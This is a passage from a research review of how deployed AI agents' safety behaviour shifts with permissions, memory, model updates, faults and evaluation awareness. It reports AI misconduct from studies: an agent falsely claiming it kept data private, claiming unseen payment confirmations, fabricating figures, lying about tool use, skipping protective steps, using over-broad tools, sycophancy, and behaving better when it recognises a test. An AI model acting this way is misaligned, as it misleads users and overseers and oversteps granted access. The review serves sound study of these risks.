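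Baek and colleagues emphasise how much the scores varied between the two environments. The largest change was in model B's correctness, which fell from 58% to 35% on the Singapore tasks. The share of fully safe runs changed by at most about 8 points in any row, which could be chance with roughly 60 runs. This is mildly encouraging for deployers, since two teams built separate versions of the same tasks and got similar safety totals. But individual tasks can differ more than the totals. On the refund task, model A was fully safe in at least 40% of runs in the Singapore environment and at most 20% in the Korean one.

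How well a model completed a task often did not match how well it protected the data. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop order was late asked for the supplier's name and prices, which company policy kept secret. In the Singapore environment, models A and C handled the order query perfectly in every run but also broke a secrecy rule each time. Model B never broke one. A deployer that measured only resolved queries would have preferred A or C.

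In one run, the agent was processing a refund when it found an internal risk flag on the customer's account. It reasoned that it must not reveal the flag, but included it in its message to the customer and then reported that it had kept the information private. A filter for planted instructions would not have prevented this, because the customer record was a legitimate input and the refund request was genuine.

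### Stronger tools than the task needs

A deployer may give an agent broad permissions for the few tasks that need them and expect it to use narrower tools the rest of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation with 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three low-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each of the six could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed a higher-privilege tool.

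The simulation made the weaker tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. An agent had five turns to retry, switch to another weaker tool, move to a stronger one or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one.

The rate was 65% for Qwen3 8B and 56% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models. Among larger models, it was about 43% for MiniMax-M2.7, under 10% for GLM-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

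The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. It switched to a stronger tool in another 13 scenarios after trying one weak tool, and in 35 more after trying two. A test with tools that always worked would have found a rate of about 1% instead of 10%. Simulated tools in safety tests often work more reliably than a busy real payment service, so such tests could easily miss this behaviour.

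These switches may not all be mistakes. After two connection errors, a human employee might also try the administrator's tool, and some managers would approve. But a connection error is not evidence that the task needs more authority, and an agent that treats it as evidence will use its broadest permissions when other systems are already failing.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably improve its choice of tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two small models and tested them before and after on AgentHarm and on their own benchmark, which measures over-privileged tool use. For Ministral 8B, the AgentHarm harm score fell from 67% to 11%, but over-privileged tool use fell only from 69% to 63%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score fell from 42% to 7%, while over-privileged tool use rose from 50% to 61%. A deployer who saw only the AgentHarm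 scores would think both models had become much safer.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for more recent models. Its benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management, and has two parts. In the first, a model reads 600 requests and, for each, picks one skill from a list of 20. A skill is a written procedure with stated limits. In the second, the model gets one of 1,543 requests with the full text of the right skill, and picks tools from a list of about 60. It only names the tools, which are never run. A model fails if it picks more than the task needs or gives no usable answer.

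The ten models' failure rates ranged from 36% to 53% for skills and from 45% to 67% for tools. These rates depended heavily on how people phrased the request.

| Model | Skill, clear request | Skill, scope unclear | Tools, clear request | Tools, broader tool more convenient | Tools, request near the skill's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 77% | 24% | 79% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 81% | 31% | 87% | 87% |
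| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 83% | 23% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 84% | 51% | 82% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 8% | 80% | 19% | 80% | 71% |

A customer who writes "sort out my account" instead of "change my delivery address" may therefore get a far more powerful procedure. Li and colleagues argue that such vague requests are normal in real use. That is plausible, but they wrote the requests themselves, and the overall rates depend on how many vague and clear requests they included. A deployer whose customers mostly make clear requests would have to reweight the results.

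The definition of failure also makes the tool results look worse. *FORTIS* counts a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even one unnecessary read-only tool. It also counts empty answers as failures. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate for tools, at 67%, but 23 points of that came from answers that were not usable. Its rate of over-privileged choices, 44%, was the lowest of the ten models.

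Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used an unnecessarily strong tool in about 3% of Yang and colleagues' scenarios and made an over-privileged tool choice for 56% of the *FORTIS* requests. Yang and colleagues offered six tools with clear differences in privilege, any of which could do the whole job. *FORTIS* offered about ten times as many, with overlapping functions, and the broader ones were easier to call because they required fewer details. A support assistant with twelve integrations and loosely worded tool descriptions is probably closer to the *FORTIS* set-up.

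### The same mistake with write access

New permissions could increase the harm even if the failure rate stayed the same. If the support assistant picks the wrong customer's order in 0.1% of its 50,000 monthly conversations, it makes 50 such errors a month. With read-only access, it quotes 50 wrong delivery dates and may disclose details of other people's orders. If it can refund up to £50, the same errors can cost up to £2,500 a month. Without the limit, they can cost about £15,000 a month if the average order is £300.

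Baek and colleagues recorded an example of this in the flight-booking task. The agent pressed the payment button and then claimed to see a message confirming payment, although the page still showed the payment form. It later claimed to see reservation details that had never appeared. Because the agent had write access to a calendar, it then created two entries for flights it had no evidence of having booked. In a chat window, the user would have seen only false statements, which they could check.

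Write access also lets one mistake affect many people. Yang and colleagues sorted unnecessary privileges into five types, including bypassing a safety check, making a permanent change where a temporary one would do, and acting on many users or systems instead of one. The last type was the rarest in most models, at 2% for GPT-5.2. It could still cost the support company the most, because refunding every customer on a list costs far more than refunding one wrong person.

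### Has anyone changed only the permissions?

None of these experiments changes an agent's permissions while keeping everything else the same. Zhao and colleagues' ten paths come fairly close, because the program and its model setting stayed the same, but each path had different tools and data, and the planted text had to change with them. Yang and colleagues always offered both weak and strong tools. The Singapore and Korean environments differed in several ways at once. Yu and colleagues' payment experiment added a single transfer tool, but it compared giving advice with taking actions, so it can't show what happens when an agent that already acts gains one more permission.

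Some permission changes alter the model's input, such as adding a refund tool, while others alter only the code behind a tool the model already has. If that code starts paying refunds immediately instead of holding them for a manager, the model is just as likely to make a wrongful first request, but the resulting harm and the agent's later actions can change.

To separate the effects of these changes, an experiment would have to test each one with the same model, scaffold, tasks and attacks. It could run the support assistant with read-only access to the payment service, then with a refund tool that holds every payment, and then with one that pays immediately. Without these results, a deployer who changes the payment service from read-only to read-write can list the new paths and estimate the cost of each error, but has no measured estimate of how much more often the assistant will make errors.

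## Can behaviour change after release with the same integrations?

Suppose the company keeps the same integrations and permissions for six months. In that time the assistant will have some very long conversations, store notes about customers, get messages in languages nobody tested, and occasionally lose its connection to the payment service. The developer may also replace the model. Any of these can change how the assistant behaves, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

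### Long sessions

In a long session, the model has to find its instructions among a great deal of earlier conversation. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested the effect on four models by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read, and 200,000 of them make roughly 150,000 English words.)

GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about 40% according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high. Grok's drop in refusals did little harm in this test because, by 200,000 tokens, it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 is more worrying because, with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less and completed somewhat more of the harmful tasks.

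The main results come from prompts with random tokens added after the task, which don't resemble real conversations. When the padding came before the task, as an earlier conversation would, the models lost their abilities more slowly. The models are also old. The experiment is good evidence that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold in long ones, but a deployer can't use it to predict whether a current model's rate will rise or fall.

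### Stored memory

Some agents keep notes or past messages and retrieve them in later sessions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent whose memory holds a summary of two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000 without authorisation, though nobody has attacked it.

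Counting such failures month by month would mislead, because the incoming messages also change. To keep the messages constant, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built the memory from the first few hundred interactions, froze it, and ran 40 fixed test messages. They repeated this with more interactions each time, and also ran each message without memory. They counted a failure only if the run with memory was unsafe, the run without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory.

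In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, the failure rate reached 30 to 50% for memory designs that search widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20% for a design that favours recent messages. These rates are far higher than a deployer should expect, because the researchers picked test messages that had already caused a failure in a pilot run. With randomly chosen messages, failure rates also rose, but were lower. The measure also excludes failures that memory prevented, so it overstates memory's net effect.

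The same group tested agents with tools on OpenClaw and a similar platform. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer notes and checked whether the agents exposed planted credentials. The exposure rate rose with memory size in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on the other platform, but with only 20 tasks, those rates represent two and six failures.

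Memory can also alter the details of a tool call. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal preferences, such as thrift or impatience, in memory and gave eight models 105 tasks where those preferences shouldn't have mattered. The models filled in worse values at rates of 38 to 83%, compared with 5 to 12% when the memories were neutral. This is another stress test, because the researchers repeatedly refined the tasks to bring out the effect. But a note that a manager likes to keep costs down could plausibly lead the support assistant to refund less than a customer is owed.

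### Does an evaluation expire?

Developers today train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), evaluate it and deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that freezing the weights keeps an evaluation valid, because users then get the same model that evaluators tested. If a model kept learning from its users, its weights after six months would differ from those evaluated.

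The essay mainly warns that a model's skills and its safety training share the same weights, so new learning could overwrite old refusals. For example, users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from user satisfaction might gradually learn to give in to anyone who objects. Constant retesting wouldn't fully solve this, because the model could also learn from the tests.

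Memory adds text to the model's context without changing its weights. This makes problems easier to repair, because a deployer can read a harmful note and delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But an old safety score may still stop applying, since the agents in the memory experiments became less safe even with frozen weights. The result of a test with an empty memory can remain accurate for the model but not for the assistant once it has accumulated memories. A tester can copy those memories and run the test again.

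The essay's examples of learning during use are hypothetical, and it says such learning hasn't reached frontier models at scale, so there is no sound measurement of how it affects their safety. For now, stored memory is the more practical concern.

### New model versions

Developers change the weights between versions, and the effects can be large. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files about a seventh as often as Mythos 5.1. Newer versions can also be less cautious. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight releases, reports substantially fewer standard refusals from newer GPT and Claude models than from their predecessors.

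Some evidence also suggests continuity between versions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families. On a test about demographic groups, the refusal measure rose only from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and harmful compliance was below 0.12% for both. A previous version's score is therefore reasonable only as a first guess for the next version's score.

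A provider can update a model without announcing it by pointing an existing model name at a new version. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model named in a company's compliance documents may then differ from the one its customers use. It is hard to say how often this changes safety behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and others in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5's long conversations reversed within two months, under the same model name.

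Other reports provide weaker evidence. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run on a GPT-4o model eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in every June run. The paper infers a silent update, but a fault in the testing software could also produce eight zeros, and the experiment didn't measure safety. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed a test one day and failed it the next, which could easily be random variation. None of this evidence supports an estimate of how much silent updates typically change safety.

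### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial on their own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

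The update had been through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, along with sensitive topics such as suicide.
- Experts tried the model by hand.
- A small number of ChatGPT users tried it in a live comparison with the existing version.

The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

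The live trial used real customers in the real product, but it failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Adding more users would have made that measurement more precise without fixing the problem.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when quantitative results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to earlier trials, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already promised changes to training and system prompts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal. Neither statement gives sycophancy rates for the old and new versions, so the size of the change is unknown.

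### System prompts and languages

The effect of a system prompt is easier to measure, because a tester can change the prompt and keep the model fixed. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary workplace tools and 108 harmful requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. Each model received every request in five languages and under two system prompts, both without added pressure and with each of five kinds of social pressure, for 194,400 trials in all. The models took harmful actions in 2.8% of trials when the system prompt told them to refuse unethical requests, and in 13.6% when it did not.

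Three Qwen3 models and two older Llama models made 68% of the substantive tool calls, nearly all of which were harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made none under either prompt. Gemini also completed all 110 harmless control tasks, so it wasn't simply avoiding the tools. Shortening the system prompt might therefore add little risk for a deployer using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, at least for requests as plainly wrong as these.

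Language also affected how often some models took harmful actions, probably because they had less safety training outside English. With the ethical instructions in place, 14 of the 30 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often, and 12 showed no difference. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increase, from 1.2% in English to 40.2% in Hindi. Rates were also higher in Portuguese than in English overall, but with these instructions Spanish and Mandarin showed no clear difference from English.

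Bonás and colleagues wrote the requests in Portuguese and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate them into English and three other languages. Bilingual people did not systematically check the translations, which may therefore explain some of the differences between languages, including the gap between Portuguese and English.

### Compressed weights

Companies that run an open-weight model on their own computers often save memory by quantizing it, which means rounding each weight slightly so it can be stored in fewer bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of six small models and several formats. Eleven of these used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, and in seven of the 11 the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The measured quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved in those seven, so a company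 that checked only quality would have approved them all.

The size of the largest falls depends partly on how refusals are scored. When a language model judged them, the biggest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Bit count alone doesn't explain the changes, because another 4-bit format never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. Rounding errors were larger in the parts of the network most associated with safety, but equally so in combinations that kept refusing. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and Kadadekar worked alone, so these figures shouldn't be applied to large commercial models.

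Some systems instead compress long documents in the model's input into a shorter internal form. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that this also lowers refusal rates. The paper suggests this happens because developers train the compressor to preserve a text's meaning, but not the signals that lead a model to refuse.

### Tool errors and outages

Yang and colleagues found that a connection error can push an agent towards a more powerful tool. Such an error can also lead the agent to skip a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 tasks that each required some protection, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a document before uploading it. Across 756 runs, they compared three conditions: the tools worked, faults occurred at random, or faults occurred in the protective step itself.

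The agents acted without the required protection in 33.5% of runs when everything worked, 37.2% with random faults, and 49.4% when the protective step failed. Qwen Plus did 58 points worse when that step failed, while DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 such runs. In 50 runs an agent dropped a protection after a fault but still finished the task in 39 of them, and those 39 would have passed a test that checked only for task completion. The support assistant could fail in the same way by issuing a refund after a fraud check timed out.

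Tool errors may be worse when they aren't obvious. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with simulated faults, and 17.3% of the runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When a tool returned only part of the data, the figure was 38.3%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

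Kaynar and colleagues don't report how often the agents fabricated answers when there was no fault, so the 17.3% can't be read as the increase due to faults. In a cleaner comparison, with the fault at the same point in the task, agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit error that the data was unavailable. Telling the agents never to invent values helped with explicit errors but not with partial data, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

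### What counts as a new configuration?

A change to the model version, system prompt, scaffold or safeguards creates a new configuration even if the integrations and permissions stay the same. Even without such a change, behaviour varies with what users write and how well the connected systems are working.

| Part of the deployment | New configuration | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version or weight format, or any learning that alters the weights | Different answers from the same version to the same request |
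| System prompt | New, removed, reworded or translated instructions | The date or the customer's name |
| Session | A new way of shortening or compressing the history | Conversations no longer than those in the tests |
| Memory | A new way of storing, summarising or searching notes | New notes, up to the amount in the tests |
| Language | A separate model or system prompt for some languages | Messages in the tested languages |
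| Tools | New rules for what happens after an error | Brief faults of the kinds in the tests |

Not every new configuration behaves differently. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving the old and new versions the same requests and measuring

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as an answer, a handover to a person or an approved action. Suppose both versions approve 300 refunds out of 1,000 requests, but the new one approves 20 that the old one declined and declines 20 that the old one approved. The approval rate hasn't changed, but D is 4%. The measure would miss a change from a £20 refund to a £50 one, because both are approvals.

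A D of 4% may also be ordinary variation. In 2023 tests of two OpenAI models, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. The deployer therefore needs to run the old version twice for comparison.

Use can also move outside the tested range while the configuration stays the same. For example, the support assistant might get its first message in Hindi, or a conversation twice as long as any in the tests. These cases belong to the untested share of use, where the existing scores put no limit on the failure rate.

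## How well do pre-release tests forecast behaviour in production?

A developer can leave less of a new model's use untested by trying the model on conversations that people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI and then compared their forecasts with what the models did after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). When two benchmarks disagree, evaluators need production traffic to tell which was right.

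### Replaying real conversations

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is about to replace it. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model, with fixed marking instructions, count each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
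5. After release, apply the same marking instructions to GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the rates.

Nobody has to write test prompts, and each situation appears in the test about as often as in use, so the results need no reweighting. The conversation openings can be long, but the simulation adds only one reply to each, so it can't show how a user would respond or what the model would do next. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

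The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tool use.

### Simulation or hard prompts?

OpenAI's usual tests include "Challenging Prompts", real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

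Three of the five cases separating the two methods concern extremist content. The hard prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they predicted no change each time, which the study counts as a miss. Excluding extremist content, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the hard prompts seven. The simulation still looks better, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

The simulation also forecasts how often each misbehaviour will occur. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast that is off by this factor would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

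### Simulation or last release's rates?

The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because much of it comes from differences between categories that hardly change from one release to the next. For example, every version of ChatGPT fabricates facts far more often than it helps extremists. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast instead gives 0.87, with almost the same median error.

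Williams and colleagues tested this comparison formally. If K of N real replies contain a misbehaviour and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A forecast receives a larger penalty when it gave the observed count a lower probability. The simulation had a lower penalty than a forecast based on the previous release's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation does better). The study therefore found no overall gain from using the simulation instead of assuming that rates would stay the same.

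A few behaviours largely decided that result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
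| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Assuming no change would have missed this increase. But the simulation also forecast large drops in fabricated facts and in calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Both behaviours became more common, and the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Without that category, the simulation and the assumption of no change would be almost equally accurate.

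The simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than last release's rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, a developer can't know which categories changed until after release. Before then, it can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the forecast was closer to the actual rate in four of them. On this small sample, a forecast of a large change is a good reason to investigate, but the forecast rate itself is not yet reliable.

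OpenAI's post calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered. The team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after the model's release and filed new predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The March set, the only one made before release, didn't clearly beat even the hard prompts (p = 0.13). In the final comparison, the simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but that comparison includes a correction the team made after seeing the results, so Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation.

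### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, this time using openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two parts:

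forecast / actual rate = (rate with old openings / rate with new openings) × (rate with new openings / actual rate).

The first part measures the change in what users wrote. The second part keeps the model and the source of the conversations the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

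The simulation misjudged the behaviour by a factor of 21, probably because it generated replies through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. OpenAI says it has since fixed this, which is encouraging for its own forecasts but less so for those of other deployers. If a difference in serving software can cause an error that large, a company that puts the model behind an entirely different scaffold should also expect some behaviour that tests did not predict.

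For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this weekly variation. A support company that measures its assistant's rate in one week should therefore not assume that it will hold for the next six months.

### New and rare failures

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. In hindsight, a search for unknown misbehaviour in that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so this one success is weak evidence of how many other kinds such a search would catch.

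For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. The team concludes that any new kind would occur no more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the search catches everything that appears at least ten times.

According to OpenAI's post, the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. With 50,000 conversations a month, the support company could see a failure that rare about three times a year. OpenAI still recommends adversarial tests to search deliberately for rare and severe failures.

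### Which deployments the study covers

The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), as well as conversations with file attachments and those of users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Several of these exclusions would apply to the support assistant, a customer-service agent built on the API with access to a mailbox and a payment service.

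The four releases were also used in much the same product. People used GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT largely as they had used GPT-5.2, which is probably why changes in what they wrote caused only modest errors. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that forecasts would hold up after a step change in what a model can do. Letting an assistant issue refunds is such a change, and earlier conversations don't show how customers write to an assistant that can pay them.

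### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can take actions. If the new model tries to issue a refund that the old one declined, the tester can't let the payment go through to see what happens next. It may also be impossible to recreate the payment service exactly as it was at that moment.

In a separate trial, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent built on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last turn of each with GPT-5.5. Whenever the agent called a tool, the simulator wrote a plausible result. It could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool calls and their results. It also had read-only access to network services.

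In a test of realism, a second model compared a real and a simulated version of the same turn and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, it would pick the simulated version half the time. It did so in 11.6% of cases with the basic simulator and 49.5% with the simulator that had all the extra information. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real sessions.

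This result is promising for agents but has some gaps. The sessions came only from cases where OpenAI had the complete code. The judge and the simulator were both built on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might have spotted more fakes. The trial predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't give production rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with that prediction.

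The simulator also depends heavily on records of past calls. A company that has run its payment service with an agent for a year could supply thousands, but a company about to connect the service for the first time has none, so its simulator would have to simulate the service's responses to an agent without examples.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs. To test how well the method works without them, Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

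Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the grader couldn't see the models' private reasoning, as an outsider usually can't, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although this increase could be due to chance.

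An error of that size is small enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but too large for choosing between two models whose failure rates differ by a third. WildChat also came from OpenAI's own users, so it may suit other developers' models less well. It contains only chats, so it doesn't cover agents' work with tools.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Realistic conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. Many tests are easy to recognise, and a model that recognises one may behave better in it than it would in use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished run and classified whether it came from a test. One monitor checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and another checked for "metagaming", OpenAI's term for any reasoning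 about oversight or feedback from outside the task.

| Source of the runs | Labelled a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
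| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means gaming the score instead of doing the task. Across all six groups of traditional tests, including two not shown, the detector labelled 98.9 to 100% of runs as tests. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

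The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The ability to spot a test when asked also doesn't mean a model will notice one unprompted. On OpenAI-Proof QA, the detector identified almost every run as a test, but the model being tested reasoned about oversight in fewer than one in 100 runs.

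The model said it was in a test in 26.8% of scheming runs, but that rate isn't typical of the individual scheming tests. Nearly all of those statements came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied more than half of the scheming runs. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never said it was in a test.

A second developer now similarly compares its tests with its deployment traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a model's frequent mentions of testing as a sign that a test is contrived, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that most almost never said they were being tested. Monitoring what these models write would not show whether they recognised a test.

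Some researchers instead use probes to detect evaluation awareness from a model's internal state. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that these probes mostly respond to the layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. A positive result can therefore mean only that the prompt was a multiple-choice question.

Models can also mistake deployment for a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models indicated they were in an evaluation 15 to 55% of the time, even when the system prompt told them they were in deployment. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the figure further. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it may also be more careful with real customers whose messages resemble one.

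### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change the model's recognition while keeping the request the same. They usually do this by steering, which means adding or removing a pattern in the model's internal state.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises two further experiments with similar results. In one, saying that it was being evaluated caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In the other, reasoning about being evaluated made models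 take fewer covert actions.

These results suggest that tests can make a model look better than it is, but steering is imprecise. The pattern that represents "this is a test" may overlap with the one that represents "refuse this", in which case removing the first directly weakens the second. To measure the overlap, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then fixed the activity of those neurons at its average across the other sentences.

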